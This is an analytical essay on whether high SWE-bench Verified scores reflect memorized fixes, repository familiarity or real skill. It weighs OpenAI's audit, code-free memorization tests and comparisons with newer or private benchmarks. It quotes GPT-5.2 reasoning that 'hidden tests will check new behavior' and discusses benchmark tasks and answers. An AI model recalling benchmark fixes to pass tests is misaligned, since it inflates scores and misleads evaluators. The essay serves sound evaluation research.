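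If a solver's patch doesn't include a function called `get_annotation` in the right file, Python can't load the test file, and every test in it fails. The issue never mentions that function name. OpenAI's reviewers tried to filter out tasks with overly specific tests when they screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but this one got through.

A model that knows today's pylint could still pass, because the project has kept the name. In Debian's copy of pylint 4.0.5, *test_utils.py* imports it. However, OpenAI presents the task as an example of an unfair test and doesn't report that any model recalled the name.

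Some tests are unfair because they check for fixes that the issue doesn't mention. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three problems with `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$. The issue given to the model describes only one of them, a missing solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is divisible by $p$, but the tests check all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the problem described and then failed on the other two. Knowing a later version of sympy would help here, but reading the function thoroughly might help too.

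The `edit_only` task falls somewhere in between. It concerns formsets, which let a web page edit several database records at once. Graham (2016), in *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, complained that Django had no way to make an "edit only" page, so the required name is the issue's own phrase with an underscore. Other names were also reasonable. The next day, in a mailing-list post with the same title, Rav (2016) proposed `can_create`. About two hours after the fix went into Django in January 2022, a developer suggested `can_add`, because Django already had names beginning with `can_`. Knowing Django's conventions could therefore lead a model to a name that fails this task's tests.

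GPT-5.2 seems to have recalled the parameter's real name. It placed the parameter in Django 4.1 or 4.2 and reasoned that the code might predate the parameter. It decided to add the parameter because "Hidden tests will check new behavior".

The name `edit_only` is older than the fix, so a model could know it without having seen the fix. In July 2019 a student, Parth Patil, announced on the ticket an attempt to build an `edit_only` mode. Patil's *GSoC Task 6* (2019), a blog post about the work, explains the parameter and includes the central code. The maintainers didn't merge that attempt, but another developer revived it in 2021, and the final commit credits Patil as a co-author. A model could therefore have learned the core of the fix from material that was public two and a half years before the merge.

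Starting from Patil's patch is fair by the date criterion. A defender of that criterion could point out that the human who finally resolved the issue did the same, and nobody would call that cheating. By the transfer criterion it is recall, because Patil's code is of little use for other issues. The transfer criterion is better for predicting performance on bugs that nobody has tried to fix yet. GPT-5.2's mention of version numbers suggests that its memory came at least partly from the release notes, which would be unfair by either criterion.

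OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points of the resolution rate. A pass on one of them is weaker evidence of recall if a solver could easily guess what the tests require. If $g$ is the chance of passing without any memory of the fix, and $r$ is the chance with it, then a pass multiplies the odds of recall by $r/g$. Suppose $r$ is 90%. If the tests require a name like `get_annotation`, $g$ might be 5%, and a pass would multiply the odds by 18. For `edit_only`, where the issue contains the phrase, $g$ might be 30%, and a pass would only triple them. These chances are guesses, but they show why the 31 tasks shouldn't all carry equal weight. OpenAI also doesn't say how many tasks it considered almost impossible in total, and if there were enough of them, some lucky passes would be likely.

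The other half of the audit allows a rough check on newer models. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these the tests required particular implementation details, in 26 they covered functions that the issue didn't mention, and the other 7 had different problems. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human.

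If so, a solver working only from the issue and the code should score little more than 83.6%. The record was 80.9% when the audit came out. Vals AI later listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, or 15 failures in 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 flawed tasks, it solved at least 67 of them, including at least 34 of the 49 whose tests require particular details.

Overly strict reviewing and good guesses probably account for some of the passes. But a model can't work out an arbitrary name by programming better, so knowledge of the later code probably accounts for a good share of the 34.

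Underspecified tests are poor measures of programming skill, but they are among the few places where recalling a fix leaves visible evidence.

### Three rules for training data

Developers who train a model themselves can decide what it sees before the test. They can exclude the benchmark's repositories altogether, exclude only the test issues, or exclude everything after a certain date. Each choice removes different material. For the `edit_only` task, with the date set at the base commit, the results would be roughly these:

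| Training material | Exclude the repository | Exclude the test issues | Exclude by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django's code before the base commit | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Patil's unmerged pull request from 2019 | Removed | Kept, unless the filter covers earlier attempts | Kept |
| Django 4.1 release notes and later code | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| The benchmark's own record of the task | Removed | Removed | Removed |

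nanoswe, a series of small open models from 2026, follows the strictest rule. Its training data consist of recorded work sessions of coding agents, with no general web text, and no session may come from any of the twelve SWE-bench projects or from copies of them. Under this rule, even practice on an unrelated Django bug counts as cheating. The developers scanned 1,587,217 sessions from 10,548 repositories, found 4,516 that broke the rule, and deleted them before training.

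The case for excluding whole repositories is that the score then measures how a model handles unfamiliar code, which is what a company with a private codebase wants to know. The exclusion also covers later versions of each repository. Outsiders can check it easily because every nanoswe record names its repository, so nobody has to judge whether a document gives away a fix.

The 2.8-billion-parameter version of nanoswe resolves 8.47% of SWE-bench Verified, and the largest version, with 5.7 billion, resolves 11.0%. These scores come close to a direct measurement of $R_0$, the rate without any knowledge of the projects, though for models far weaker than the leading ones. They may not match $R_0$ exactly, because other projects use Django and show parts of how it works, and the agents that produced the sessions may have known Django themselves. The rule would be much harder to apply to a model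 trained on general web text, because tutorials, forum answers and blog posts like Patil's are outside the repository.

Excluding only the test issues is far less demanding. This rule, which SERA follows, treats only training on those issues as cheating and allows everything else about the project. The argument for it is that human maintainers learn a project by fixing its other bugs, so a model should be able to do the same. It also preserves a lot of useful training data. Its weakness is that it allows later versions of the code, which include earlier fixes. A training task based on a 2023 Django bug, for example, comes with the 2023 code, so a model can learn the fix for an older test issue without training on the issue itself.

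A date limit counts knowledge of the repository's history as fair up to a set date and as cheating after it. SWE-Spot, which trains models to specialize in particular repositories, uses this kind of rule. Of the three rules, a date limit comes closest to matching the position of a maintainer who opens a new issue, so it also comes closest to measuring $R_1$.

SWE-bench Verified covers many years, which makes it difficult to choose a single cutoff date for training data. A cutoff in early 2019 would hide the answers to most 2019 issues, but it would also withhold three years of legitimate Django history from a model working on the `edit_only` task. A cutoff in January 2022 would restore that history but let in the 2019 fixes. Dates on web pages are also unreliable. Patil's blog post is dated 13 June 2019, but it links to a pull request that appeared five weeks later. A developer can avoid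 both problems by testing on issues newer than all of the training data, but those issues may be easier or harder than the old ones.

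## What can models say about a bug without seeing the code?

Anyone can leave a project's code out of the prompt, though few people can choose what goes into a model's training data. If a model is given an issue without the code and still answers a question that seems to need it, the answer must have come from the issue text, from training or from a lucky guess.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tried this on ten models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2024 and 2025. They concluded that memorization may partly drive high scores on SWE-bench Verified. Their results show that the models had learned a lot about the benchmark's issues, but it is harder to tell which kind of knowledge this was.

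### Three tests with the code taken away

In the file test, the prompt contains only the project's name and the issue text, and the model must name one file that needs changing. The answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the path of any file in the gold patch. A random guess would almost never succeed, because the projects in SWE-bench Verified have about 760 Python files on average.

But few guesses are uninformed. The title of the Django login issue, for example, mentions `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, and the correct file is `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. A model might remember this from the patch. But Django's documentation also includes the setting `django.contrib.auth.backends.ModelBackend` for people who customize logins, and that setting contains the file's path with dots instead of slashes. Many Django users could therefore name the file without having opened it.

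The function test is harder. Liang and colleagues took tasks whose fix changes existing functions and deleted those functions from the file. They gave the model the issue and the rest of the file, asked it to write the missing functions, and measured how much of its text matched the human version. A function can be written in many ways, so long stretches of identical text suggest that the model has seen the human version before.

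In the continuation test, the model gets the lines just before the fix and continues from there. Depending on the model, the continuation was exactly right for 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks in Verified.

The continuation result needs a baseline, even though it looks like the most direct evidence of recall. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that on a code-completion benchmark, having a project in the training data raised the rate of exact matches by up to 60% compared with unseen projects. A model trained extensively on Django will complete a lot of Django code exactly, whether or not that code is part of a bug fix. The useful baseline is therefore the model's exact-match rate on other code from the same project.

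Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, made that comparison for three newer Claude models, on a benchmark built from the commit histories of 140 Python projects. The models had memorized parts of the projects, but none of them recalled the benchmark's changes better than it recalled other code that the same projects had published before the training cutoff. This shows that a model can recall a particular change simply because it recalls much of the project. It doesn't rule out that models memorized the fixes in SWE-bench Verified specifically, because that benchmark, unlike the new one, has circulated as a set of test questions for years.

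### Two high scores and two low ones

Liang and colleagues knew that a single accuracy figure would be hard to interpret, so they compared several sets of issues. Four of them matter most:

- the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified
- 200 random tasks from the rest of SWE-bench
- 344 newer issues from three of the same projects (183 from Django, 119 from sympy and 42 from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library), all created after SWE-bench's own tasks
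- issues from other popular Python projects, such as pandas, a library for working with tables of data

They also tested the models on C# issues and refactoring tasks, where the models mostly did much worse. Those results are weaker evidence about memory, because the C# tasks use a different programming language and the refactoring instructions average only 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 451 for an issue in Verified.

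The best file guesser was OpenAI's o3. Claude 4 Opus reproduced the most function text.

| Issues | o3 named a right file | Claude 4 Opus's overlap with the true function |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 13.9% |

These numbers come from the paper's December 2025 revision. The numbers in the June 2025 version are nearly the same except for the other projects, where o3 scored 52% and Opus 17.7%.

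For the newer issues, the paper's text reports that the models named the right file in 50% to 68% of cases, but its chart shows about 43% to 59%. The chart is more reliable because it gives a value for each model, and none is close to 68%.

Some issues reveal which file is at fault, as the `kernS` issue does by naming the module. Liang and colleagues found path information in 27% of the issues in Verified, 21% in the rest of SWE-bench, 29% of the newer issues and about 16% of the issues from other projects. They therefore also scored the models on only the issues with no file path or import statement. For o3, accuracy on the four sets fell to 70%, 63%, 50% and 46%.

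Averaging over all ten models in the June version makes the pattern clearer:

| Issues | All issues | Issues that mention no path |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular projects | 46.1% | 37.7% |

In the right-hand column, scores seem to fall in one large step between tasks in SWE-bench and issues outside it. Scores are 57% to 59% on SWE-bench tasks, whether or not they made it into Verified, and 38% to 39% on issues outside the benchmark, whether or not they come from the same projects. Liang and colleagues instead describe a gradual decline from Verified to the rest of SWE-bench to the newer issues, and they take it as a sign that models know the most famous tasks best. But Verified's small lead over the rest of SWE-bench is well within sampling error, and one version of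 GPT-4o did better on the rest.

The filter is crude because it removes paths and import statements but leaves in class names such as `ModelBackend`. For anyone who knows Django, that name identifies the file nearly as well as a path would. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) notes that several issues in Verified even list the files to change.

### Which version of the function does the model know?

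To score the function test, Liang and colleagues count runs of five consecutive tokens. If every word counts as one token, the check `if username is None or password is None` has eight tokens and therefore four such runs, starting with "if username is None or". The overlap is the share of the runs in the model's function that also occur in the reference function. In symbols, let $P$ be the model's function and $X$ the reference, and let $c_P(g)$ and $c_X(g)$ be the number of times a run $g$ occurs in each. Then

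$$O(P, X) = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(c_P(g),\, c_X(g)\big)}{\sum_g c_P(g)}.$$

Taking the smaller of the two counts prevents a model from scoring well by repeating one matching phrase.

Raw overlap has an obvious weakness as a measure of fix recall. Most fixes change a small part of a function and leave the rest alone, so a model that has memorized the old, buggy function will match most of the fixed one too. The December version of the paper deals with this by subtracting one overlap from the other:

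$$\Delta_5 = O(P, \text{fixed function}) - O(P, \text{buggy function}).$$

Consider a function of 100 tokens, all of them different, in which the fix replaces a single token near the middle. The function contains 96 runs of five tokens, and five of them include the changed token. Three hypothetical models would score as follows:

| What the model writes | Overlap with fixed function | Overlap with buggy function | $\Delta_5$ |
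|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed function, exactly | 100% | 94.8% | +5.2 points |
| The buggy function, exactly | 94.8% | 100% | −5.2 points |
| Its own version, sharing 24 of 96 runs with the unchanged code | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The model that has learned only the buggy function, not the fix, has a negative $\Delta_5$ but a raw overlap of 94.8%, which would look like strong evidence of contamination. General knowledge of the project's names and style raises both overlaps by about the same amount and cancels out, so $\Delta_5$ is much better than raw overlap at separating knowledge of the fix from knowledge of the project.

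$\Delta_5$ is an imperfect measure because a model that works out the fix from the issue will also write something closer to the fixed function, even without having memorized it. It also doesn't distinguish memory of the patch from memory of the project's later code, since both contain the same new lines.

The June version gives both overlaps for eight of the ten models, and subtracting them produces these values in percentage points:

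| Model | Verified | Newer issues, same projects | Pandas and PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.1 | −2.3 | +2.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +4.7 | −1.7 | +2.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus | +6.2 | −2.0 | +3.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | +2.4 | −3.2 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | +2.2 | −3.3 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| o3-mini | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

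On Verified, all eight models wrote functions closer to the fixed code than to the buggy code, but on newer issues from the same projects, six of the eight wrote functions closer to the buggy code. Raw overlap does not show this change.

A model probably tends to reproduce whichever version of the code appears more often in its training data. Most copies of Django on the internet contain the fix for a 2019 bug, but most still contain a bug that the maintainers fixed shortly before the training cutoff or after it. The last column also fits this explanation. In the June version, the issues from other projects are the earliest available ones from pandas and PyTorch (a machine-learning library), whose fixes have been public for many years, and all eight values are positive.

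If the models were working out the fix from the issue text, they should lean toward the fixed code on newer issues as well as older ones, since both describe what is wrong. They mostly don't do so on the newer issues, so memory of later code is a better explanation for the positive values on Verified.

Still, the values are small. Opus has the largest, 6.2 points, which is the difference between its 35.0% overlap with the fixed functions and its 28.8% overlap with the buggy ones. Most of the text it reproduced was probably code that the fix never touched, and remembering that code helps an agent almost not at all, since it can read the buggy function in the repository. Fixes in Verified average about 14 lines, so perfect recall should usually produce a much larger difference than 6 points. Small fixes are an exception because they cap $\Delta_5$ at a few points even with perfect recall, as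 the 100-token example shows.

Some of the smaller values may also be noise. GPT-4.1's highest $\Delta_5$ was 4.8, on a few dozen C# tasks, and there is no particular reason to think it memorized them. Its $\Delta_5$ on Verified was only 0.8.

### Particular issues or particular projects?

Liang and colleagues distinguish instance-specific memorization, which is recall of exact issues and their solutions, from repository-bias memorization, in which models know some projects much better than others because the training data contain more of them. This is close to the difference between fix recall and repository familiarity. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop from SWE-bench to newer issues in the same projects to instance-specific memorization, and the low scores on other projects to repository bias.

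The paper's numbers don't support the second claim very well. If the models had special knowledge of Django, sympy and scikit-learn, they should do clearly better on new issues in those projects than on issues in other projects such as pandas. On issues that mention no path, they averaged 39.0% on the newer issues and 37.7% on the other projects. With 244 issues in one set and 132 in the other, chance could easily produce a difference of five points in either direction. Of the 20.8-point gap between Verified and the other projects, 19.5 points already appear between old and new issues within the same projects.

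This favors exposure to particular issues over special knowledge of the twelve projects as an explanation. Familiarity may still matter, though. Pandas is one of the most widely used Python libraries, and a model may know it as well as it knows Django. Comparing two famous projects can't show how much worse a model would do on an obscure one.

The exposure could have come through copies of the benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues' public dataset includes the tasks that OpenAI later left out of Verified, but not the newer issues or those from other projects. The big drop in file scores is between the tasks in that dataset and the issues outside it. Age alone explains this drop less well, since the early pandas and PyTorch issues are also old but have low scores.

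But there are other possible explanations for the gap between old and new issues.

OpenAI's screeners removed vague issues from Verified, and a clear issue makes the file easier to guess. This can't explain much, because the models did almost equally well on the rest of SWE-bench, which consists of tasks that the screeners rejected, never examined or left over. A difference in selection between SWE-bench as a whole and the newer issues is harder to rule out. Jimenez and colleagues discarded most of their candidates for SWE-bench. If the newer issues were selected less strictly, they might be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

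*Changes in the projects.* Developers move files, split them and add new ones. A model trained on Django as it was in 2022 will name some wrong paths for a 2024 issue and miss modules added since then. Its score is then low because it lacks the up-to-date familiarity that any active maintainer would have, not because it hasn't memorized the fix. Early PyTorch issues could cause the reverse problem, because a model trained on today's layout may never name a file that the developers deleted years ago. The similar scores on newer issues and on other projects might then be partly a coincidence.

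This second explanation is more serious. In the notation from the first section, the test was supposed to isolate $R_2 - R_1$, the contribution of the later history. But using new issues removes both the fix and the most recent part of the project's past, which belongs to $R_1$, so the drop on newer issues could exaggerate fix recall.

An error in the opposite direction is also possible. The newer issues postdate SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, but not necessarily each model's training cutoff. Some of the models trained on data from 2024 or later, so they may have seen fixes for some of these issues too.

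### Adding a list of files

Telling a model the project's layout is one way to separate knowledge of the layout from memory of the issue. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the files a fix would change, first from the issue alone and then from the issue and a list of every file path in the project. The models saw no code in either case.

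For comparison they used 500 issues from BeetleBox, a large collection of bugs, which they drew from five projects including Ansible and Apache Airflow. They also used two batches from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. Claude 3.7 named at least one right file in these shares of cases:

| Issues | Issue text only | With list of files |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 71.0% | 82.4% |
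| BeetleBox (500) | 44.6% | 59.8% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 38.5% | 81.7% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 30.0% | 70.0% |

A model can often infer from file names which file a bug report concerns. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models have probably seen the tasks in Verified, because the prompts contain too little information to solve the problem logically, but the results on issues from January 2025 suggest otherwise. The models' stated knowledge cutoff is November 2024, so neither could have learned those fixes in training. Yet when given a list of files, Claude 3.7 scored within a point of its Verified result on the January issues, and Claude 3.5 scored slightly higher on them, at 87.2% compared with 83.6% on Verified.

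The list added 43 points to Claude 3.7's score on the January issues but only 11 on Verified. The model apparently already knew most of what the list contained for Django, sympy and the other Verified repositories. This repository familiarity explains a large part of the gap that first seemed to come from memorized tasks.

Prathifkumar and colleagues put more weight on a stricter measure, the share of issues for which the model names every file in the fix. By this measure, scores are still much higher on Verified even with the list, at 73% against 44% for the January issues. But fixes that touch several files are harder to get completely right, and the benchmarks probably differ in how common such fixes are. Working from the issue alone, Claude 3.7 found all the files in 89% of the Verified cases where it found any, compared with half of such cases for the January issues, roughly as expected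 if most Verified fixes change a single file.

BeetleBox fits the pattern less well. Even with a list of files, Claude 3.7 scored more than 20 points lower there than on Verified, perhaps because BeetleBox's projects are larger or their file names less helpful. Giving models a current list of Django's files along with new Django issues would settle the matter. If they then did as well as on SWE-bench tasks, outdated knowledge of the layout would explain the drop that Liang and colleagues found. If they still did much worse, memory of the particular issues would be the better explanation.

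### The same question for newer models

All the models in these two studies are now old. In OpenAI's audit, later models could still recall parts of some tasks without seeing any code, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* describes similar signs of recall. A few 2026 papers repeat some version of the file test, usually as a side check.

The most informative is Naagarajan (2026), in *GraphScent*, on the three sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. Each model got the project's name and the issue text and could name up to five files. On issues that don't mention the right filename, the results were:

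| Model | Four well-known projects (119 issues) | 84 other projects, issues from 2025–26 (63 issues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 8.4% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 19.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B (largest) | 38.7% | 11.1% |

Only one of the four well-known projects, the web library requests, is in SWE-bench, and it supplies about a tenth of the issues, so copies of SWE-bench can't account for the high scores. Going from the smallest model to the largest added 30 points on the well-known projects and 8 on the others. Better reasoning should help on both, so most of the extra gain probably comes from the larger model's greater knowledge of well-known projects.

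This comparison, which Liang and colleagues' experiment lacks, is between projects that appear often in a model's training data and projects that barely appear there. It suggests that familiarity matters a great deal for this task. But the two sets differ in date as well as fame, so some of the gap could again be due to fixes that were in the training data.

*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on 66 bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. Without seeing any code, the model found 43.9% of the relevant files from a bug report that included its issue number and 42.7% without the number. Given only the project and the issue number, it found none, whereas a task ID was enough for Gemini 3 Flash in OpenAI's audit. GPT-5.4 evidently hadn't associated these issue numbers with their fixes. It might still have recognized a bug from the description, but a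 model could also get this result by knowing how such systems work and where their developers tend to put code.

### What a good guess is worth

None of these studies gives the same test to people. Liang and colleagues treat 76% as suspiciously high for a model that can't see the repository, but a Django maintainer might well do better. The ideal person to test would be a former maintainer who stopped following the project before anyone reported the issues. They would know the repository but not its later history, so their score would show how well someone can do from familiarity alone. Until somebody runs that comparison, a high score on file guessing is weak evidence that a model has memorized the fixes. The drop on newer issues and the change of sign in $\Delta_5$ are better evidence, because they don't depend on how well an expert would do.

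It is also unclear how much good guesses contribute to the resolution rate. *SHERLOC* (2026) measures this for localization, using the open model Qwen3-235B on SWE-bench Verified. With search tools, a map of the repository and the full issue, the system found 81.3% of the files that needed changing. Given only the issue text, with all file paths masked, the model still named 57.9% of them.

When the researchers masked the paths in the issue but left the tools in place, the result fell by only 1.3 points, to 80.0%, so the tools made up for nearly all the missing information. Tools can probably also replace most of what a model gains from remembering paths from training, since knowing that the login code is in `backends.py` saves an agent only a search or two. A model could therefore do extremely well on the file test even if remembering paths adds very little to its resolution rate.

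Remembering the changed lines could help a model much more, because it can't find them by searching the repository at the base commit. The function test comes closest to measuring this kind of memory, and its strongest result was Opus's 6.2 points.

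## Do scores fall on new issues and on unfamiliar repositories?

A more direct test than file guessing is to give the model the code, have it resolve whole issues, and compare its score on fixes it could have seen in training with its score on fixes too new for it to have seen. Comparing its scores on well-known and unknown repositories similarly tests how much familiarity helps.

### Four groups of tasks

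A complete comparison needs four groups of tasks. Suppose that all four are equally difficult and that a model gets the following resolution rates, which are invented:

| | Fixed before the training cutoff | Fixed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar repository | 80% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar repository | 55% | 55% |

In the familiar repositories, the model scores 10 points lower on new issues, whose fixes it can't recall, so fix recall adds about 10 points. On new issues, it scores 15 points higher in familiar repositories than in unfamiliar ones, so familiarity adds about 15. In the notation of the first section, 80% is $R_2$, while 70% and 55% are estimates of $R_1$ and $R_0$. The rate in the unfamiliar repositories doesn't change at the cutoff because the model's training data contains nothing from them, including their old fixes. A company's private code would fit this description.

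Real tasks are never so well matched. Suppose that newer issues are harder, which costs the model 12 points in both rows, and that the unfamiliar repositories are smaller and simpler, which adds 8 points in both columns:

| | Fixed before the training cutoff | Fixed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar repository | 80% | 58% |
| Unfamiliar repository | 63% | 51% |

The model is the same, but the estimate of fix recall has grown from 10 points to 22, and the estimate of familiarity has shrunk from 15 to 7. We can correct the recall estimate using the bottom row. The model can't have memorized any fixes in unfamiliar repositories, so its score drops 12 points there because the new issues are harder. Subtracting 12 from 22 gives 10 again. This works only if new issues are harder by the same amount in both kinds of repository. Correcting the familiarity estimate would take data that isn't in the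 table, namely a separate measure of how hard the two groups of repositories are, such as how long people new to both groups take to resolve issues in each.

### Newer issues in the same projects

The study that comes closest to filling the table is by Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* They built SWE-bench-Live from 1,319 issues that users opened between January 2024 and April 2025 in 93 Python projects. Eight of these projects also supply tasks to SWE-bench. The best-scoring setup was Claude 3.7 Sonnet running in OpenHands, an open-source agent program, with up to 60 steps per task. The researchers ran the same setup on SWE-bench Verified:

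| | Older issues | Issues from 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench projects | 43.2% (Verified, 500 tasks) | 23.0% (216 tasks) |
| Other projects | No result | 18.9% (1,103 tasks) |

The right-hand column mixes fixes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have seen with fixes it couldn't. The model's stated knowledge cutoff is November 2024, and the issues are spread fairly evenly over the 16 months, so users opened most of them before the cutoff. The 20-point drop in the top row is therefore weaker evidence of a large effect of fix recall than it appears to be.

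The newer tasks are also harder. The median fix in SWE-bench-Live edits 24 lines in two files, whereas fixes in Verified average about 14 lines and mostly stay within one file. This agent resolved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose fix changes fewer than five lines in a single file, but under 10% of those whose fix touches three or more files or exceeds 100 lines. It resolved none whose fix touches seven or more files. Its 48% on small fixes is above its 43.2% on Verified as a whole, but a fair comparison would use its score on Verified's small fixes alone, which is presumably higher than 43.2%.

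Two other differences probably widen the gap. Human reviewers removed unclear and unfair tasks from Verified, while SWE-bench-Live uses an automated process that checks only whether the tests behave as they should. The mix of projects also differs, with Django and sympy supplying 61% of Verified, while pylint and Sphinx supply 44% of the newer tasks from shared projects.

Zhang and colleagues also report results by quarter, which avoid most of these problems because the same automated process produced all the tasks. The resolution rate stayed roughly level from early 2024 to early 2025, dipping slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and then recovering. If the model had passed many tasks by remembering their fixes, its score should have fallen around the cutoff and stayed lower. It didn't, so recall of recent fixes probably contributed little. Recall could matter more for fixes from 2019, because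 far more copies of the code contain them.

In the right-hand column, the model did 4 points better on SWE-bench projects than on others. The smaller group has only 216 tasks, so sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about −2 to +10 points. The figure may also understate the value of familiarity, because the SWE-bench projects are larger, averaging 744 files compared with 383 for the others. Projects with more than 500 files rarely had a resolution rate above 5%, while small ones often exceeded 20%, so based on size alone, the SWE-bench projects should have scored lower.

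However, some of the 4 points may come from something other than the model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that existing agents may be implicitly optimized for the SWE-bench projects. For example, developers who tune an agent program on SWE-bench might settle on instructions that happen to suit the way Sphinx organizes its tests. The other projects aren't unknown, either. Every project in SWE-bench-Live came from a pool of projects with over 1,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), and the list includes Keras, a famous machine-learning library. As with pandas in the file-naming test, this comparison can't show how much worse a model does on code it has barely seen.

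### Before and after a model's release

For *SWE-rebench*, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories and tested each model five times with the same simple agent program. They reported separate scores for issues from January 2025 and for those from March and April 2025, and marked the models released after 1 March.

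Running several models on the same two batches helps account for differences in difficulty between them. A model from 2024 can't have seen the fixes in either batch, so any change in its score must come from the tasks or from chance. If a newer model had seen the January fixes but not the spring ones, its score should fall on the spring batch relative to the older models' scores.

The four older models averaged 9.6% on the January tasks and 11.4% on the spring tasks, so the spring batch was probably slightly easier. The nine entries for newer models averaged 13.8% on both. The absence of a similar gain of almost 2 points for the newer models is consistent with recall having given them a small advantage in January.

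An effect of 2 points is too small to distinguish from chance here. The reported percentages imply about 117 tasks in the January batch and 105 in the spring batch. GPT-4.1 had the largest drop, from 31.1% to 26.7%, and Badertdinov and colleagues call it the only noticeable decline. Their error margins cover variation between runs of the same tasks, but not chance differences in which issues arose each month. With batches this small, those differences could easily account for a drop of 4 points. Release dates are also a conservative proxy for training cutoffs. Developers usually stop collecting data months before releasing a model, so some of the newer models may not have seen the January fixes either.

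The same study compares seven openly available models' scores on Verified and the spring tasks, and all seven scored lower on the spring tasks. The newer of two versions of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 11.3% to 9.3%. Badertdinov and colleagues conclude that contamination might have inflated some models' scores on Verified. But this comparison is between diagonally opposite cells of the four-cell table, old issues in famous projects and new issues in a varied collection, so it combines the effects of recall, familiarity and difficulty.

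Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score. They trained a language model to judge whether a task's tests are fair, and it agreed with human labels in 67% of the validation cases.

Comparing the two DeepSeek-V3 versions gives slightly better evidence. The March 2025 version beat the December 2024 version by 4.5 points on Verified and by 2.6 points on the January tasks, but scored 0.6 points lower on the spring tasks. We would expect this pattern if the March version had merely seen more of the older fixes, but a small improvement on all the tasks might also produce it, since scores on recent tasks vary by a point or more between runs.

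### Code that was never public

A private codebase can provide the unfamiliar row without any guesswork about fame. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, built a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. It has three parts:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases bought from startups, which remain private.
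- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories and is also private, although the repositories themselves are not.

All the open-source repositories have copyleft licenses, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on them. The licenses can't prevent such training, though, and OpenAI found some contamination in the public set when it questioned models. The commercial set is better protected because its code isn't on the internet.

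Every model with comparable scores did worse on the commercial set. The 2025 results come from Deng and colleagues, who limited the public runs to 50 steps and $2 per task and apparently set similar limits for the commercial runs. The 2026 results come from Morph, which sells AI coding services. Morph copied both sets of scores on 14 September 2026 from the leaderboards of Scale AI, the benchmark's developer.

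| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark (2026) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
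| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Some published gaps are much larger, mainly because the runs had different limits. Morph lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public set and 9.1% on the commercial set, a gap of almost 34 points. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, the higher score comes from a run with up to 250 steps and no cost limit. With limits of 50 steps and $2, the same model scored 17.6% on the same public tasks, so the limits account for about 25 of the 34 points.

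The remaining gaps are hard to interpret because the two sets contain different repositories, and resolution rates vary widely between repositories. In some public ones, every model resolved less than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models resolved more than half. Suppose a repository's resolution rate typically differs from the average by 15 points. A comparison of 11 repositories with 18 would then have a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a gap of 10 points could be chance even if the two groups were equally hard on average. Nine models scored lower on the commercial set, but their results are not independent evidence of a gap because all nine attempted the same tasks.

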